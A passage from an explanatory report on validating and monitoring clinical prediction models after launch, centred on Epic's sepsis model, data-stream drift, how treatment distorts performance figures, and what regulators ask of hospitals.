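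Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses decision trees and lets hospitals fine-tune it on their own patients' data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each fine-tuned it. The table shows results at the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity in each system.

| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, per patient | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
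| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per true alert, 12-hour window | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But no single threshold would have suited all four sites, partly because each had its own fine-tuned model. Wong and colleagues suggest the model is better at predicting sepsis that starts before admission, which would help explain the higher AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth.

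Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without fine-tuning in a silent run at three Boston-area hospitals. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts per true one. When they assessed predictions hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts per true one.

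The first method makes the model look better because patients without sepsis had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, which left little time for a false alert. Wong and colleagues also assessed individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. These results are not directly comparable with those of Tuttle and colleagues, who compared patients at the same hour of their stay and so removed any benefit from knowing that sepsis usually starts early. A hospital should ask for results for whole stays as well as individual predictions, since staff receive alerts one at a time.

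Many hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Monitoring several data streams

Outcomes take days or weeks to arrive, so staff should first monitor the inputs and predictions. They can use the silent run to measure how much these normally vary.

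| What to track | How often | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with each modality, its delay and its age at prediction | Daily | A failed feed or a change in ordering |
| Alarms per 100 patients | Daily | A sudden change in workload |
| Distribution of key variables and of each encoder's output | Weekly | A new device, unit or patient mix |
| Gate or attention weights | Weekly | Growing reliance on one modality |
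| Difference in log-odds between the full model and the records-only version | Weekly | A fault in one modality |
| Calibration, sensitivity and PPV, with and without each modality | Quarterly, or when enough outcomes are available | A real loss of accuracy |

The age of each input matters because software may keep using old data. Lu and Nemati carry each patient's latest X-ray forward until a new one arrives. If the image feed failed, most current patients would still appear to have an X-ray, so the share of patients with one would fall only slowly. Their records encoder uses the time since each measurement to give old values less weight, but their gate formula doesn't include the X-ray's age.

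Staff would ignore the monitoring if it produced too many warnings. Twelve measures checked weekly make 624 checks a year. If staff investigate every value outside the normal 95% range, they can expect about 31 false warnings a year. A limit of three standard deviations would reduce this to about two, but small changes would take longer to detect.

### When one stream changes

In the earlier late-fusion example, which weights the records and the X-ray equally, a new X-ray machine added 2 to the image's log-odds. An EHR upgrade could cause an error of the same size. If it delays laboratory results and the software fills the gaps with average values, the records' log-odds might fall by 2 for a patient with abnormal results.

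| | Before | New X-ray machine | Delayed laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from records | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Log-odds from X-ray | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk from the full model | 44% | 68% | 22% |
| Risk from the records-only version | 27% | 27% | 5% |
| Full model minus records-only, in log-odds | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The gap between the two models grows by the same amount in both cases, so staff can use it to detect a fault but not to identify the source. They can safely switch to the records-only version if the cause is the new machine, but if the cause is delayed results, switching would cut the predicted risk further, from 22% to 5%. Switching automatically whenever the models disagree would therefore be dangerous. Staff should first check the delays and each modality's log-odds.

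Staff can compare image scores from the new X-ray machine with those from the old one before any outcomes are available. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, 100 patients on each machine are enough to estimate the difference in average score to within about 0.4. The comparison is fair only if similar patients use both machines, which is unlikely if one is portable. Subtracting the difference cannot restore the ranking of patients if signs that the encoder needs are not visible in the new images, and checking that requires outcomes.

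If an upgrade delays results, staff should repair the data feed and pause the affected alarms in the meantime. Retraining the model on delayed results would be a mistake if the delay is temporary, because the retrained model could do worse once results arrive on time again. Before any planned upgrade, staff should run the old and new feeds side by side and compare the predictions for the same patients.

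### How treatment distorts later performance figures

A model can look less accurate when staff act on its alarms and prevent the outcomes it predicted. In the earlier example, 100 of the hospital's 1,000 patients have the outcome, and the model raises 80 true alarms and 180 false ones. If staff now treat the patients who trigger alarms and prevent half of the 80 outcomes, 40 of the true alarms will look false.

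| | Without treatment prompted by alarms | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed by the outcome | 80 | 40 |
| Alarms not followed by it | 180 | 220 |
| Outcomes without an alarm | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| PPV | 31% | 15% |
| Patients without an alarm who stay free of the outcome | 97% | 97% |

The model is as accurate as before, but 40 successful alarms now count as false. Retraining the model on these data would teach it that such patients are at low risk.

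Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction based on the number of outcomes that the alarms prevented:

share of outcomes prevented = (treatment effect × share treated after launch) − (treatment effect × share treated before launch)

If treatment prevents the outcome in 25% of those who receive it, and the share treated rises from 10% to 26%, the additional treatment prevents the outcome in 4% of patients, or 40 of the 1,000. Counting these 40 as true alarms brings the PPV back to 31%. In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the same 16-point rise in treatment biased the observed sensitivity by about 40% and the PPV by about 65%, and their method largely removed the error.

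The correction requires a trustworthy estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to obtain because doctors tend to treat sicker patients. It also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not suit a model that updates its predictions every hour. Withholding alarms from randomly chosen patients would give a more reliable answer, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alarms.

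Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The sepsis definition that Wong and colleagues used requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help create the diagnosis it predicted. They found no change in sepsis rates after the launch, which is reassuring. But all four sites had already been using alerts from the older version, so the comparison cannot show what happens when a hospital first introduces them.

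In the worst case, a model harms patients and still looks accurate. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of those patients may die, which seems to confirm the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that such a model can keep a good AUROC, and that a falling AUROC can be a sign that a model is helping patients.

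After launch, the model's accuracy is easiest to interpret in patients who trigger no alarm, provided that staff do not see or act on their scores. If the model predicts an outcome in 3% of these patients and 6% have it, something has probably gone wrong. To find out whether the alarms help, the hospital needs to compare patient outcomes between units with and without alarms, which it can do if it launches the model in stages.

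### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act covers monitoring after a product reaches the market. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes carrying this out with technical checks such as input drift and delays, clinical checks such as missed cases and results by patient group, and organisational checks such as staff training. It advises developers and hospitals to divide these duties in their contracts. The list omits comparisons between hospitals, which a developer with several customers should add.

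The FDA and European authorities stress continuous monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included a plan for surveillance after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

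TRIPOD+AI, the AI version of the TRIPOD guideline, covers how to report the development and testing of prediction models. Wong and colleagues followed it and gave separate results for each health system. However, a model can be completely reported and still fail at another hospital. Poursoltan and colleagues also point out that such guidelines do not explain how to produce evidence from routine use, when alarms are already changing care.

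### Repeated validation at small hospitals

The differences between Epic's four test sites strongly support local validation, and changes in equipment and care are a reason to repeat it. But many health systems lack the staff and software for routine monitoring, and a small hospital may learn little from a yearly test. With 20 outcomes a year, an estimated sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points. The hospital could easily overlook a serious decline or spend money investigating an apparent decline that was due to chance.

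Ten such hospitals using the same model could together collect 200 outcomes a year and reduce the margin to about ±6 points. As in the Hoboken test, they would need to share only their results. A failure at one hospital could still be missed in the combined figure, so each would need to monitor its own inputs and alarm rate. These checks don't require outcome data, and the developer could build them into the software.

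A small hospital should therefore test the model on its own past records before launch, monitor the model's inputs continuously and pool outcome data with similar hospitals. It should repeat the local test after a major change, such as a new X-ray machine or an EHR upgrade, instead of on a fixed date each year. If it can't staff even the input checks, a records-only model is a better choice because it has fewer data streams to monitor.
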